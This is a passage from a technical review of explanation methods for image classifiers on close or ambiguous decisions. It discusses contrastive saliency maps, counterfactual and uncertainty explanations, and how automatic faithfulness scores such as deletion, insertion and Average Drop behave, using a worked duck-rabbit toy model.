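The maps for the duck score and the rabbit score both rank the outline first, and as heatmaps they would look much alike. Each is exactly faithful to its score. Neither explains the choice, because the outline adds 2 to both sides. The map for the difference gives the outline nothing and shows the duck cue narrowly outweighing the rabbit cue. The duck cue is also the only sufficient set and the only necessary set. On its own it gives "duck" by 1 to 0, and hiding it changes the label to "rabbit" by 2.9 to 2. (The outline alone produces a tie, which we don't count as "duck".)

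The model is unsure because the two cues nearly cancel. Hiding the rabbit cue raises confidence in "duck" to 73%, and hiding the duck cue raises confidence in "rabbit" to 71%. Hiding both leaves an even split. Each cue therefore causes uncertainty only while the other is visible. A map with one number per part can't show this dependence.

Another reason to distrust a map of a single score is that it can change while every confidence stays the same. As we saw with softmax, adding the same amount to every class score doesn't affect the confidences. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret that applies this to gradients. A network with the scores $d$ and $0.9r$ would give the same confidences as ours for every drawing, but its duck map would leave out the outline. The difference map would be identical for both networks.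 If we add a class that doesn't share the outline, such as "teapot", the outline matters because it helps explain why the label is an animal at all.

### Shared evidence in real networks

In *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, Vermeire and Martens (2020) applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class score back through the network to the pixels, to a photograph of a chihuahua. The heatmaps for "chihuahua", "French bulldog" and "tennis ball" were hard to tell apart. This is only one picture, and it is unclear from the heatmaps alone whether the network used the same evidence for all three classes or the method was too crude to separate them.

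Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, found more direct signs of shared evidence in a ResNet50 network. They split the network's internal activity on beagle pictures into ten recurring patterns, or concepts, and applied Integrated Gradients to the beagle score minus the score of another breed. For the English foxhound, which the network often confuses with the beagle, several concepts raised both scores substantially, so their effects partly cancelled out in the difference. One concept that was important for the beagle score alone mattered much less for this pair. Another strongly favoured foxhound, although it came from pictures of beagles. When the other breed was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which is less often confused with the beagle, more of the concepts favoured beagle.

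Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two top-ranked concepts changed the difference between the two classes' scores more than removing two random ones. The ranking's advantage over an ordinary ranking for the class was clearest for concepts that favoured the rival class. Visser and colleagues warn that ten concepts can't fully reproduce the network's activity, so the sign and order of the results are more dependable than their size. A feature found only in foxhounds may also be missing from a list of beagle concepts, which would understate the evidence for foxhound.

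Subtracting one class's map from the other's is simpler. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) does this to train two-class networks, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. The rescaling would mislead people if they were shown the result, because it turns our difference map of 0, 1 and −0.9 into 0.47, 1 and 0, so the irrelevant outline looks moderately important and the rabbit cue seems to have no effect. A difference map needs a visible zero and a separate colour for each direction.

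The three-part model is also an easier case than the real drawing, because it puts the two cues in different places. In the duck-rabbit, the same long shapes form both the bill and the ears. If they add 1 to the duck score and 0.9 to the rabbit score, the difference map gives them 0.1 and is almost blank there. This difference is correct, but it hides two large effects. Visser and colleagues avoid this by also showing each concept's effect on each score separately.

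### Does the map change when the class does?

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, turned the worry about near-identical maps into a test. For each picture, they made a map for the class the network ranked first and another for the class it ranked second. They then measured how many of the top 5% of pixels the two maps shared. A method passed on a given network if a statistical test showed that the median overlap was below 50%. They sampled 1,000 validation images for each network and kept those it classified correctly, so they did not choose images for ambiguity or close scores. These are the ImageNet results for CASE, their own method, and five methods from the Grad-CAM family:

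| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

DenseNet's good results depend on which layer the feature maps come from. In the layer used here, fewer than 20 feature maps were active for a typical class. When Williamson and colleagues switched to a later layer, where nearly all the feature maps were active, only CASE and Score-CAM still passed.

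CASE starts from the gradient of a class score with respect to the feature maps, as Grad-CAM does. It also computes gradients for the three classes that the network most often confuses with this one, and averages them. It then removes the part of the original gradient that points in the same direction as the average:

$$g^{\perp} = g - \frac{g\cdot\bar g}{\lVert\bar g\rVert^2}\,\bar g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient for the class being explained and $\bar g$ is the average gradient for the confused classes. CASE multiplies the feature maps by the remaining gradient and sets negative values to zero.

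In the three-part model, with rabbit as the only confused class, the duck gradient is (2, 1, 0) and the rabbit gradient is (2, 0, 0.9). The formula turns these into a duck map of (0.34, 1, 0) and a rabbit map of (0.4, 0, 0.9). Each animal's own cue now ranks first, so the maps differ where they should. The outline keeps some credit in the duck map because the formula subtracts only 83% of the rabbit gradient. The duck map also doesn't show that the rabbit cue counted against "duck".

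But low overlap is not always desirable. If we ask what raised each score, the maps for duck and rabbit in the three-part model ought to share their top-ranked part, so correct maps would fail the test. A network that treats "laptop" and "notebook computer" as nearly the same should also produce nearly the same map for both. Two random maps, however, would pass easily because they would share only about 5% of their top pixels. Score-CAM passed on ResNet even though, according to Williamson and colleagues, its maps in their ResNet examples were often identical for the two classes or missing.

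CASE can also give the most weight to the wrong feature. Suppose the rabbit score were $0.2s + 0.09r$. The outline would then be the main reason for choosing duck, since it adds 1.8 to the difference between the two scores and the duck cue adds 1. But the rabbit gradient would still point in the same direction, so CASE would still give the outline 0.34 and the duck cue 1. CASE also chooses its contrast classes based on the network's usual mistakes rather than the image being explained. For "drake" these would probably be other water birds, and removing what they share with a drake wouldn't explain why the network chose drake over rabbit.

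Masking the 5% of pixels that CASE ranked highest lowered ResNet's confidence by 14.1 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for Grad-CAM, a difference that could be chance. On VGG, LayerCAM and Score-CAM caused significantly larger drops than CASE. Williamson and colleagues reply that shared evidence can matter more for confidence than distinctive evidence does. That is a fair defence, but it means we can't tell from this test whether CASE has found what separates the two classes. To find out, we would need to measure how masking changes the gap between the two classes' scores.

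### Why this breed, and why a dog at all?

Besides choosing a rival class, we can ask about a whole group of classes. We can score "animal" by taking the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the duck and rabbit scores. In the three-part model, the gradient of this score is 2 for the outline, 0.52 for the duck cue and 0.43 for the rabbit cue. The rabbit cue therefore supports "animal" but counts against "duck rather than rabbit". The question has to be stated with the map, because it determines whether the rabbit cue should have a positive or a negative value.

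Elisha and colleagues based four scores on this idea. They grouped classes using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and adapted existing explanation methods to each kind of question. They then blacked out between 10% and 90% of the image in order of attribution and summarised the changes in confidence as the area under a curve. The table gives their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where higher is better. IIA is related to Integrated Gradients but also uses the network's inner layers.

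| Question | What the score rewards | IIA | Grad-CAM | SHAP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why sports car and not convertible? | Sports car stays ahead after masking the evidence for convertible | 25.1 | 22.6 | 15.9 | 13.5 |
| Why sports car and not other cars? | Sports car falls and other cars rise | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Why a car? | All cars fall, on average | 46.2 | 42.6 | 33.2 | 27.6 |
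| Why a car and not a truck? | Cars fall and trucks rise | 36.4 | 32.5 | 26.9 | 23.5 |

Elisha and colleagues conclude that faithful explanations are easier to produce for groups than for single classes. They plausibly suggest that this is because cars differ from trucks more than sports cars differ from convertibles. But the rows of their results table use different formulas, so a higher score in one row doesn't mean that faithful explanations are easier to produce there. The scale of the scores is also unclear. The average confidence of five kinds of car can't fall by more than 20 percentage points, because their confidences add up to at most 100%, yet the group scores are well above 20.

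The methods rank in the same order in every row, so the four scores may mostly reflect general quality rather than how well a method suits the question. The table compares only methods adapted to each question, so to find out whether asking the right question helps, we would also need to see how an ordinary "Why sports car?" map does on the contrastive scores. Several of the researchers also helped develop IIA, the top-ranked method.

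Visser and colleagues give better evidence that closely related classes are hard to separate. They removed the two concepts that mattered most for choosing beagle over foxhound. This also changed the classifier's preference for dogs over everything else, so the concepts were partly about being a dog. When the rival class was less closely related, removing the top concepts tended to affect the chosen pair more specifically.

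### Removing evidence until the label changes

Vermeire and Martens approach the contrast by altering the picture. Their method, SEDC, divides it into segments and searches for a small group whose removal changes the label, which amounts to an approximate necessary set. It first tries removing each segment alone. If no single removal changes the label, it keeps the one that lowers the predicted class's score the most and tries removing each of the other segments as well. For the chihuahua, covering two of the 37 segments, both near the nose, with the picture's average colour changed the label to "French bulldog".

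SEDC doesn't let the user choose the rival class, just as the user can't choose the label left after hiding a complete set. A variant called SEDC-T does allow this choice, and it selects segments by comparing the rival's score with the predicted class's. The choice of rival can change the explanation. For an image of a man in military uniform, the explanation against "suit" included his name tag, medal ribbons and buttons. When the rival was "bow tie", SEDC-T removed the ribbons and a button but left his bow tie in place.

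Comparing the two scores also helps the search avoid shared evidence. Suppose the duck cue consists of two parts worth 0.5 each, and the rabbit cue is worth 0.3. The duck score is 3.0 and the rabbit score is 2.3, and no single removal changes the label. If SEDC ranks removals by the class score, it removes the shared outline first, because that lowers the duck score most, and then has to remove both duck parts as well. SEDC-T starts with a duck part and removes only the two duck parts. Checking smaller subsets of SEDC's answer would correct it here. Among 100 cat pictures, such a check found a smaller set in two cases and ran out of time in two others.

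Vermeire and Martens also removed the top segments ranked by LIME and SHAP, using as many as SEDC had needed for the same picture. This changed the label in 48.7% of cases for LIME and 61.9% for SHAP, which shows that the segments that contribute most to a class are often not the ones that keep its score above those of other classes. SEDC scored 100% because it searches until the label changes, so its higher score doesn't show that LIME and SHAP misdescribed the network.

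The failures of SEDC-T are more informative about ambiguous images. Vermeire and Martens ran it on 2,121 pictures whose predicted label differed from the official one, with the official label as the target. It reached the target within 15 seconds for 86% of them, but failed on 36 of the 57 pictures of a computer mouse labelled "desk" and on 27 of the 65 labelled "desktop computer". Both objects were present in all these failures, so both labels were defensible. In one picture, the network still didn't predict "mouse" when everything except the mouse was covered.

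SEDC-T can only remove evidence from an image, so it works only if the classifier can assign the rival class based on what remains. It might well fail on the duck-rabbit drawing, because covering the duck's bill also covers the rabbit's ears.

### Two classes in debate

A debate can present evidence for both classes without reducing it to a single difference. *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025) describes a method that trains one software agent for each class. For a given picture, the agents for the network's two highest-ranked classes take turns putting forward a visual feature. Each agent then uses its own small classifier to check whether the other's feature makes the predicted label more or less likely. The agents can disagree about this, so one may treat a feature as support for the label when the other offered it as an objection.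 The exchange stops when they agree on the label or have little new to add.

This format suits the duck-rabbit, since both sides could point to the same long shape. However, the debate takes place outside the original network, using features from a simplified copy that learns a separate list of typical patterns for each class. With DenseNet-121, the copy's labels based on the features used in the debates matched the original network's for 99% of animal faces and 96% of human faces. But the copy and the original can agree on a label for different reasons, and the copy also matched 97% of the labels from a human-face network with random weights.

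Kori and colleagues report that the agents reach agreement less often for "uncertain" models, by which they mean the networks with random weights. But this held in only two of their four comparisons between a random network and a properly trained one. With DenseNet-121, for example, the agents agreed on 9% of human faces for the random network and 42% for the trained one, but on animal faces they agreed on 26% for the random network and 24% for the trained one. The experiments didn't compare close decisions with clear ones, so we don't know whether a long or unresolved debate indicates that the network's decision between two classes was close.

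### Explaining the uncertainty itself

Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, argue that when a network's prediction is uncertain, we should explain the uncertainty instead of the prediction. An uncertain prediction may depend heavily on chance factors, such as the random starting values used in training, and an explanation of it will reflect them. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers some support. As the researchers added noise to photographs of leaves, the network's uncertainty rose and the attribution maps became less stable. But as with Kanamugire and Djoumessi's blood cells, the noise itself may have made the maps unstable.

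CLUE looks for the smallest realistic change to a picture that would make the network certain. Changing the pixels directly can achieve this with what looks like meaningless noise. CLUE therefore uses a second network that has learned to generate pictures like those in the training data from a short list of numbers, $z$. It adjusts $z$ to minimise

$$L(z) = H\big(y \mid G(z)\big) + D\big(G(z),\,x_0\big)$$

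$G(z)$ is the generated picture, $H$ is the classifier's uncertainty about its label $y$, and $D$ is the distance from the original picture $x_0$. For one badly formed handwritten digit, the generated picture showed a similar digit with its lower part corrected. The differences between the two pictures show which strokes made the classifier unsure.

To test CLUE, Antorán and colleagues trained another generator on real data and used it to produce artificial data for which they could calculate each label's true uncertainty. They could then check whether a change to an input had removed real ambiguity or only made the classifier more confident. CLUE did better than the existing alternatives. In their user study, the explanations also helped people predict which new inputs would leave the network uncertain.

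For the duck-rabbit, we could remove the uncertainty by making the drawing more like a duck or more like a rabbit. A single CLUE would show only one of these changes and might suggest that the animal is really a duck with something wrong with it. Antorán and colleagues noticed that different starting points can give different answers. *δ-CLUE* (2021) builds on this by searching for a varied set of changes within a fixed distance of the original in the generator's space. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) optimises for variety directly and adds a method that summarises the changes needed across many inputs. A pair of pictures, one clearly a duck and one clearly a rabbit, would explain well why the network was unsure. But the pictures depend on the generator. One trained on photographs may make a line drawing look more like a photograph,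 and the differences would then have little to do with ducks and rabbits.

Other researchers map the uncertainty onto the original pixels. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) describes a way to do this with an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task. The method makes an attribution map for each network's prediction and scores each pixel by how much its value varies between the maps. The scores show where the networks disagree, but they can miss a close decision. If every network gave "duck" 52.5% with the same attribution map, the variance would be zero at every pixel even though the decision was close.

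Jeong and colleagues separate two causes of uncertainty, missing evidence and conflicting evidence. They train a network to output an amount of evidence $e_k$, never negative, for each of $K$ classes, and then compute

$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{T} \qquad u = \frac{K}{T} \qquad T = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k + 1)$$

$b_k$ is the belief in class $k$, and $u$ measures how much evidence is missing. With two classes, evidence of 9 for each gives beliefs of 0.45 and 0.45 and a $u$ of 0.1. Evidence of 0.1 for each gives beliefs of about 0.05 and a $u$ of 0.91. An ordinary confidence score would be 50% in both cases. The first case fits a drawing that strongly suggests two different animals, and the second fits a smudge. In one small photograph of a cat, the network's beliefs were 0.35 for "cat" and 0.37 for "dog", and the conflict map highlighted the face and upper body.

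Jeong and colleagues make the conflict map from the attribution maps of all classes with a belief above 0.1. It marks places where two of those maps are both positive and similar in strength. In the three-part model, only the outline qualifies. The duck cue and the rabbit cue each support only one class, so both get zero. The conflict map therefore answers a fourth question, about which parts of the image support both classes, and misses the two cues that push the decision in opposite directions.

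Jeong and colleagues tested the conflict maps by masking the highlighted pixels and checking whether the network's measure of conflict fell. It generally fell more than when they masked the least highlighted pixels first, but the difference was small on some datasets. For small photographs of animals and vehicles, the difference was 0.08, compared with 0.20 in the corresponding test for ordinary belief maps. For handwritten digits, only five of the tested images had any conflict to remove. The researchers tested only correctly classified images and chose those with the highest belief in each class, which excluded most of the close decisions that conflict maps are meant to explain.

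## Automatic scores for explanations, and how they behave on close decisions

Jeong and colleagues tested their conflict maps by masking pixels and measuring the change in the network's output. Most comparisons of explanation methods use scores of this kind, because a program can compute them for thousands of pictures without asking anyone what the pictures show, which could help when people dispute the label. But every score has a standard of correctness built into it, and researchers have tested these scores mostly on pictures with one accepted label.

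### How the common scores work

The deletion score measures how quickly a network loses confidence in a class as the highest-ranked pixels disappear. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) describes the procedure for classifiers:

1. Rank the pixels by their attribution.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels with the masking value, a few at a time.
3. Record the network's confidence in the class after each step.
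4. Compute the area under the resulting curve, which is roughly the average confidence over all the steps.

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} f_c\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the picture after $k$ steps and $f_c$ is the network's output for class $c$. A low score is good because it means the output fell early. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, masked 448 pixels at a time, so a 224 by 224 picture took 112 steps.

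Insertion starts from a fully masked picture and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a high score is good. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that inserting the most important pixels first produces the same pictures as deleting the least important first. The insertion and deletion scores use only the ranking of the pixels, as Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) note in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*. Three pixels with attributions of 2, 1 and 0 therefore get the same score as if their attributions were 1.01, 1 and 0, although the two maps would look quite different.

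A network may fail on masked pictures only because it has never seen any. ROAR ("remove and retrain") addresses this objection by masking the top-ranked pixels in every picture, training a new network on the masked pictures and measuring how far accuracy falls. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Sara Hooker and colleagues, who proposed ROAR, found that several methods did little better than a random ranking.

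However, the new network may not use the same evidence as the old one. Suppose the original network recognises ducks only by their bills. If we mask every bill, the new network can learn to use webbed feet, and its accuracy may hardly fall even though the maps were right. ROAR also gives one result for a whole dataset, so it can't show whether the map for a particular duck-rabbit is correct. Nourelahi and colleagues left it out because retraining would have taken too much computation.

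Guided backpropagation and deconvolution failed the weight randomisation test, which replaces a network's learned weights with random ones and checks whether the map changes. If the map barely changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* introduced this test and found that some existing methods were independent of both the model and the training data. A method can pass and still be wrong, since even a map of random numbers would pass because it changes every time.

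Researchers score a map's overlap with a hand-drawn box in several ways. In the pointing game, a map passes if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box. A stricter version draws a second box around the highlighted area and requires the two boxes to have an intersection over union above 0.5. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) acknowledges that such scores penalise even a faithful map if the classifier relies on the surroundings. A faithful map may also cover only part of the object. Somani's *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (2025) gives the example of a map that marks an aeroplane's wings but not its body.

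| Score | Good result | Standard of correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The output falls early | The output depends on the top-ranked pixels |
| Insertion | The output rises early | The top-ranked pixels are enough to produce the output |
| ROAR | A retrained network is less accurate | The top-ranked pixels carry information about the label that the other pixels lack |
| Weight randomisation | The map changes | The map depends on what the network learned |
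| Outline overlap | The map lies on the object | The network uses the object that people labelled |

A high overlap score can also be uninformative. Nourelahi and colleagues cite a finding that a simple blob in the middle of the picture passes the stricter box test on about 52% of ImageNet photographs. They therefore dropped objects that filled more than half of the picture. To remove ambiguous images, they also dropped every picture with more than one box.

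### One close decision, two winners

A deletion score can depend on which output we record, as the three-part model of the duck-rabbit shows. Its duck score is $2s + d$ and its rabbit score is $2s + 0.9r$, where $s$ is the shared outline, $d$ is the duck cue and $r$ is the rabbit cue. One map ranks the parts in the order $s$, $d$, $r$, and another ranks them in the order $d$, $s$, $r$. The table shows the output as we delete the parts in each order.

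| Output recorded | Order | Nothing deleted | One part | Two parts | All three | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in "duck" | s, d, r | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.289 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Confidence in "duck" | d, s, r | 0.525 | 0.289 | 0.289 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Duck score | s, d, r | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Duck score | d, s, r | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |

Lower is better, so the second order scores better on confidence and the first scores better on the duck score. Insertion, where higher is better, gives the same reversal. Mean confidence is 0.56 for the first order and 0.62 for the second, while the mean duck score is 2.0 for the first and 1.75 for the second.

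Both rankings are correct, but the first explains the duck score and the second explains the choice of duck over rabbit. In this example, recording confidence tests the explanation of the choice. *Poly-CAM* (2022) defines deletion and insertion by the confidence after softmax, while *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) uses the class score because confidence also depends on the scores of other classes. The reversal comes from arithmetic in an invented model, and apparently no one has measured how often it happens in real networks.

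Using the class score can also affect which order wins. The network with the scores $d$ and $0.9r$ always gives the same confidences as the three-part model, but its mean duck scores would be 0.5 for the first order and 0.25 for the second, so the second order would now win on both outputs.

The simplest output to record for "Why duck rather than rabbit?" is the gap between the "duck" and "rabbit" scores. In the three-part model, the mean gap is −0.175 for the first order and −0.425 for the second, so it ranks the two orders the same way as confidence in "duck" does. With 1,000 classes the two measures could differ, because confidence in "duck" also falls if masking raises the score for "teapot".

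*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* notes that results also depend on whether researchers record confidence in the predicted class or in the official one. If the official label of our drawing were "rabbit", deleting the duck cue would raise the recorded confidence from 0.475 to 0.711. A map that correctly explained the answer "duck" would then appear to fail.

### What low confidence does to a score

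Nourelahi and colleagues showed that deletion scores depend heavily on the network's initial confidence. They applied nine explanation methods to 12 networks and 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Some of the networks had been trained on adversarial examples, which made them less confident. ResNet-50's average confidence was 0.89 with ordinary training and 0.56 with adversarial training.

Across ten of the networks, the rank correlation between the network's confidence for an image and the deletion score was 0.78, whichever method made the map. Some of this correlation comes from differences between the networks, because the calculation pooled them. Insertion and deletion scores had a correlation of 0.86. A high score is good for insertion but bad for deletion, so the two usually ranked maps in opposite orders. For example, two versions of GoogLeNet produced similar-looking maps for a picture of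 a pay phone, but the map from the adversarially trained version had the better deletion score and the other map had the better insertion score.

Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using these scores to compare networks with different levels of confidence. The same should apply to comparing ambiguous pictures with clear ones, but this is an inference because they had removed pictures with several objects. The deletion curve for a picture at 52.5% starts lower than the curve for one at 99%, so the first picture will tend to get a better deletion score even if its map is no better. Dividing each curve by its starting value, as *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* does with class scores, makes pictures easier to compare. It can't remove the reversal, because the curves for both orders of the same picture are divided by the same number.

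Close decisions are also easy to overturn. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports that deleting pixels in the order ranked by its Integrated Gradients maps lowered the output fastest at first, but the decline then stalled. The review links the early fall to adversarial examples, so masking a few pixels may change the output without removing the evidence behind it. We expect this to happen more easily when the top two scores are nearly equal, as with the small set of pixels from Kelly and Chockler's ladybug. But nobody seems to have measured how deletion curves vary with the gap between the scores.

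This is a particular problem for scores that record only whether the label stays correct, such as one that *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports alongside deletion and insertion. Such a score would count a drop of just over 0.1 in the duck-rabbit's gap as damage, because it would change the label. It would not count a drop of 3 in a picture with a gap of 5, because the label would stay the same.

### The masking value and unfamiliar pictures

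In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) computed deletion scores for more than 15 explanation methods with ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 masking values, including noise, single colours and local averages. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the masking value.

Picard and colleagues also proved that this can happen with a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Suppose one pixel has the value 1 and the weight 1, and another has the value 0.2 and the weight 2. Replacing a pixel with zero lowers the output by its value times its weight, which is 1 for the first pixel and 0.4 for the second. The gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion therefore give the best ranking. If masking adds random noise instead, the expected size of the change depends only on the weight, so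 the second pixel matters more. In their proof, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are then best.

Insertion rankings were more stable, but for a worrying reason. Picard and colleagues conclude that maps score well on insertion mainly by quickly restoring something the network can recognise. They measured how far the network's internal representation of each partly masked picture was from that of the nearest training picture. About 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from pictures close to it.

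*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) used random masking to show that deletion has the same problem. Masking isolated pixels can disrupt a network even if those pixels carry little information about the label, so part of the drop in its output is unrelated to whether the map is right.

Picard and colleagues found that the network still confidently predicted some class for most fully masked pictures. On a close decision, even a slight bias from the mask could change the label. Suppose that deleting the duck-rabbit's outline would leave scores of 1.0 for duck and 0.9 for rabbit, but the grey patch that covers it adds 0.2 to the rabbit score. Rabbit would then score 1.1, and the label would change from duck to rabbit. The deletion curve would suggest that the outline had favoured duck, although it supports both animals equally. This example is an inference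 from the arithmetic, and the study did not test it.

*Learn to Rank* averages its scores over masking with black, the mean colour and blur. This makes the result less dependent on one masking value, but it can also hide cases where one method performs best with black and another with blur. Readers need to see both results in those cases.

Picard and colleagues propose a different masking picture for each network, which they adjust until the output of the network's second-to-last layer is as close to zero as possible. This picture removed information better than existing masking values while staying closer to the training data. They argue against filling masked areas with realistic scenery, because if a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it, a program that adds more snow leaves the evidence in place. On close decisions, their method is limited because the last layer adds a separate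 fixed amount to each class score. A picture that contains no information for the network may therefore still favour duck over rabbit.

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) introduced a score that uses both ends of the pixel ranking and was meant to make rankings consistent across masking values. Picard and colleagues tested the score with more methods and masking values and found that it did not make the rankings fully consistent.

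### Scores that contradict each other

Some scores highly rate maps that explain nothing. Average Drop multiplies a picture by its attribution map, which darkens the parts not highlighted, and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls. A lower score is better. A map that highlights everything leaves the picture unchanged. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, 2021) reports an Average Drop of 0.38 for such a map, called Fake-CAM, and 32.99 for Grad-CAM, using ResNet-50.

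Average Drop can be almost useless on a close decision because it hardly separates a map of the deciding evidence from a map of the shared evidence. In the three-part model, showing only the duck cue, which is the deciding evidence, raises confidence from 52.5% to 73%, which counts as no drop. Showing only the outline, which is shared evidence, lowers confidence to 50%, a drop of 2.5 percentage points.

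*On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues, 2023) compared several scores on 50 photographs with records of where people looked, using a ResNet50 network, seven real explanation methods and two trivial maps. Fake-CAM, one of the trivial maps, had the best Average Drop but the worst deletion score. Among the real methods, deletion had a rank correlation of 0.71 with Average Drop but only 0.43 with a score based on very small changes to the picture, and with seven methods the lower figure could easily be chance.

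Plausibility scores sometimes conflicted with other scores. Maps that matched people's gaze better tended to raise the network's confidence less often when it was shown only the highlighted areas (correlation −0.86). By one of the two measures of gaze match, a blob in the middle of the picture did better than five of the seven real methods. *Poly-CAM* still calls visual assessment the gold standard for comparing methods, but for a duck-rabbit, visual assessment would mostly show which animal the assessor had in mind.

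In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues tested 14 scores on nine explanation methods and three dummy maps: random numbers, a central blob and the output of an edge detector. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with one. When masked pixels were replaced with black, no two faithfulness scores were significantly correlated in all three settings. The Deletion score gave the random map a good rank with ResNet-50, and no faithfulness score consistently ranked all three dummies badly.

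They also compared the rankings from four masking values. For deletion, the correlation between two of these rankings was sometimes below 0.2. A version that masks whole patches was much more consistent, with correlations above 0.85, but it also gave the random map a good rank, so a score can be misleading even when its rankings agree across masking values.

Their results for randomisation tests also matter for ambiguous images. One test compares the map for a class with the map for another class chosen at random. A random map did well on this test in some settings, so the test has the same weakness as Williamson and colleagues' overlap test. With 1,000 classes, a random choice would also select any particular rival only about one time in 999.

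*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* extends such comparisons to 17 methods and 20 scores, in 7,560 combinations. It also warns that conflicting scores make rankings unreliable. In *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) conclude from their experiments that existing evaluations don't compare maps fairly or meaningfully. They add that the maps reveal too little about how classes relate, which is what we most need to know about a close decision.

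Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) that researchers calculated the same scores in different ways and that the scores could be statistically unreliable. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different scores and reporting where they disagree. That is sensible, but averaging scores that measure different things would be a mistake, as it was for maps. A map's score is also only weakly linked to how well people perform when using it.

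### Two breeds that look alike

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, came closer to testing ambiguous images. They combined four photographs into a mosaic, two of a target class and two of other classes. A map for the target class should put its positive values on the target photographs, so they defined precision as

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{positive attribution on the target photographs}}{\text{positive attribution on the whole mosaic}}$$

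One set of mosaics combined tabby cats with sports cars, and another combined Bernese mountain dogs with Greater Swiss mountain dogs, which look similar to most people. Each of these sets had 100 mosaics per class, and a third set had 10,000 mosaics drawn from all the ImageNet classes. Every mosaic shows more than one class, so a person could defend more than one label for it.

Fresz and colleagues then checked whether precision ranked eight explanation methods in the same order from one mosaic to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for rankings that agree no more than they would by chance.

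| Network | Cats and cars | Mountain dogs | All ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| VGG11 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.56 |

When the classes looked alike, precision also fell and the ranking of the methods became much less consistent. This is evidence that a score can stop distinguishing between methods when two classes share most of their features. It doesn't show that the maps got worse, because if both breeds have features that raise the score for "Bernese mountain dog", a faithful map of that score should mark both. Fresz and colleagues accept that their assumption probably fails here.

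ResNet50 ranked one breed first on 42% of the mountain-dog mosaics and the other on 49%. This near-even split could come from many close decisions or from confident decisions in both directions, and the study doesn't report the gaps between the two breeds' scores.

Other scores seemed far more reliable on the same mosaics. Sensitivity, the share of attribution on the target photographs that is positive, had an alpha of 0.98 for the four methods that can produce negative values. But the network-based method B-cos produces hardly any negative values, so its sensitivity will be high wherever its positive values fall. The consistent ranking may mostly reflect how often each method produces negative values.

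### Newer scores and what they were tested on

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* describes ROAD, which avoids retraining by blending each masked area into its surroundings. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) compute it by masking 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels, starting once with the least important and once with the most important, and averaging the differences in confidence. If we mask one and then two parts in the three-part model, the average difference is 0.21 when the order is outline, duck cue, rabbit cue, and 0.44 when the order starts with the duck cue. ROAD would also score the second order higher, because it measures confidence.

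Domeniconi and colleagues combine ROAD with two other measures in a score called ARCC:

$$\text{ARCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{\text{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}$$

Coherency is the correlation between the original map and a new map made after using the original to mask the picture. Complexity measures how much of the picture the map highlights. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, three trivial maps scored low on both ROAD and ARCC, although one of them had scored well on Average Drop and an older combined metric.

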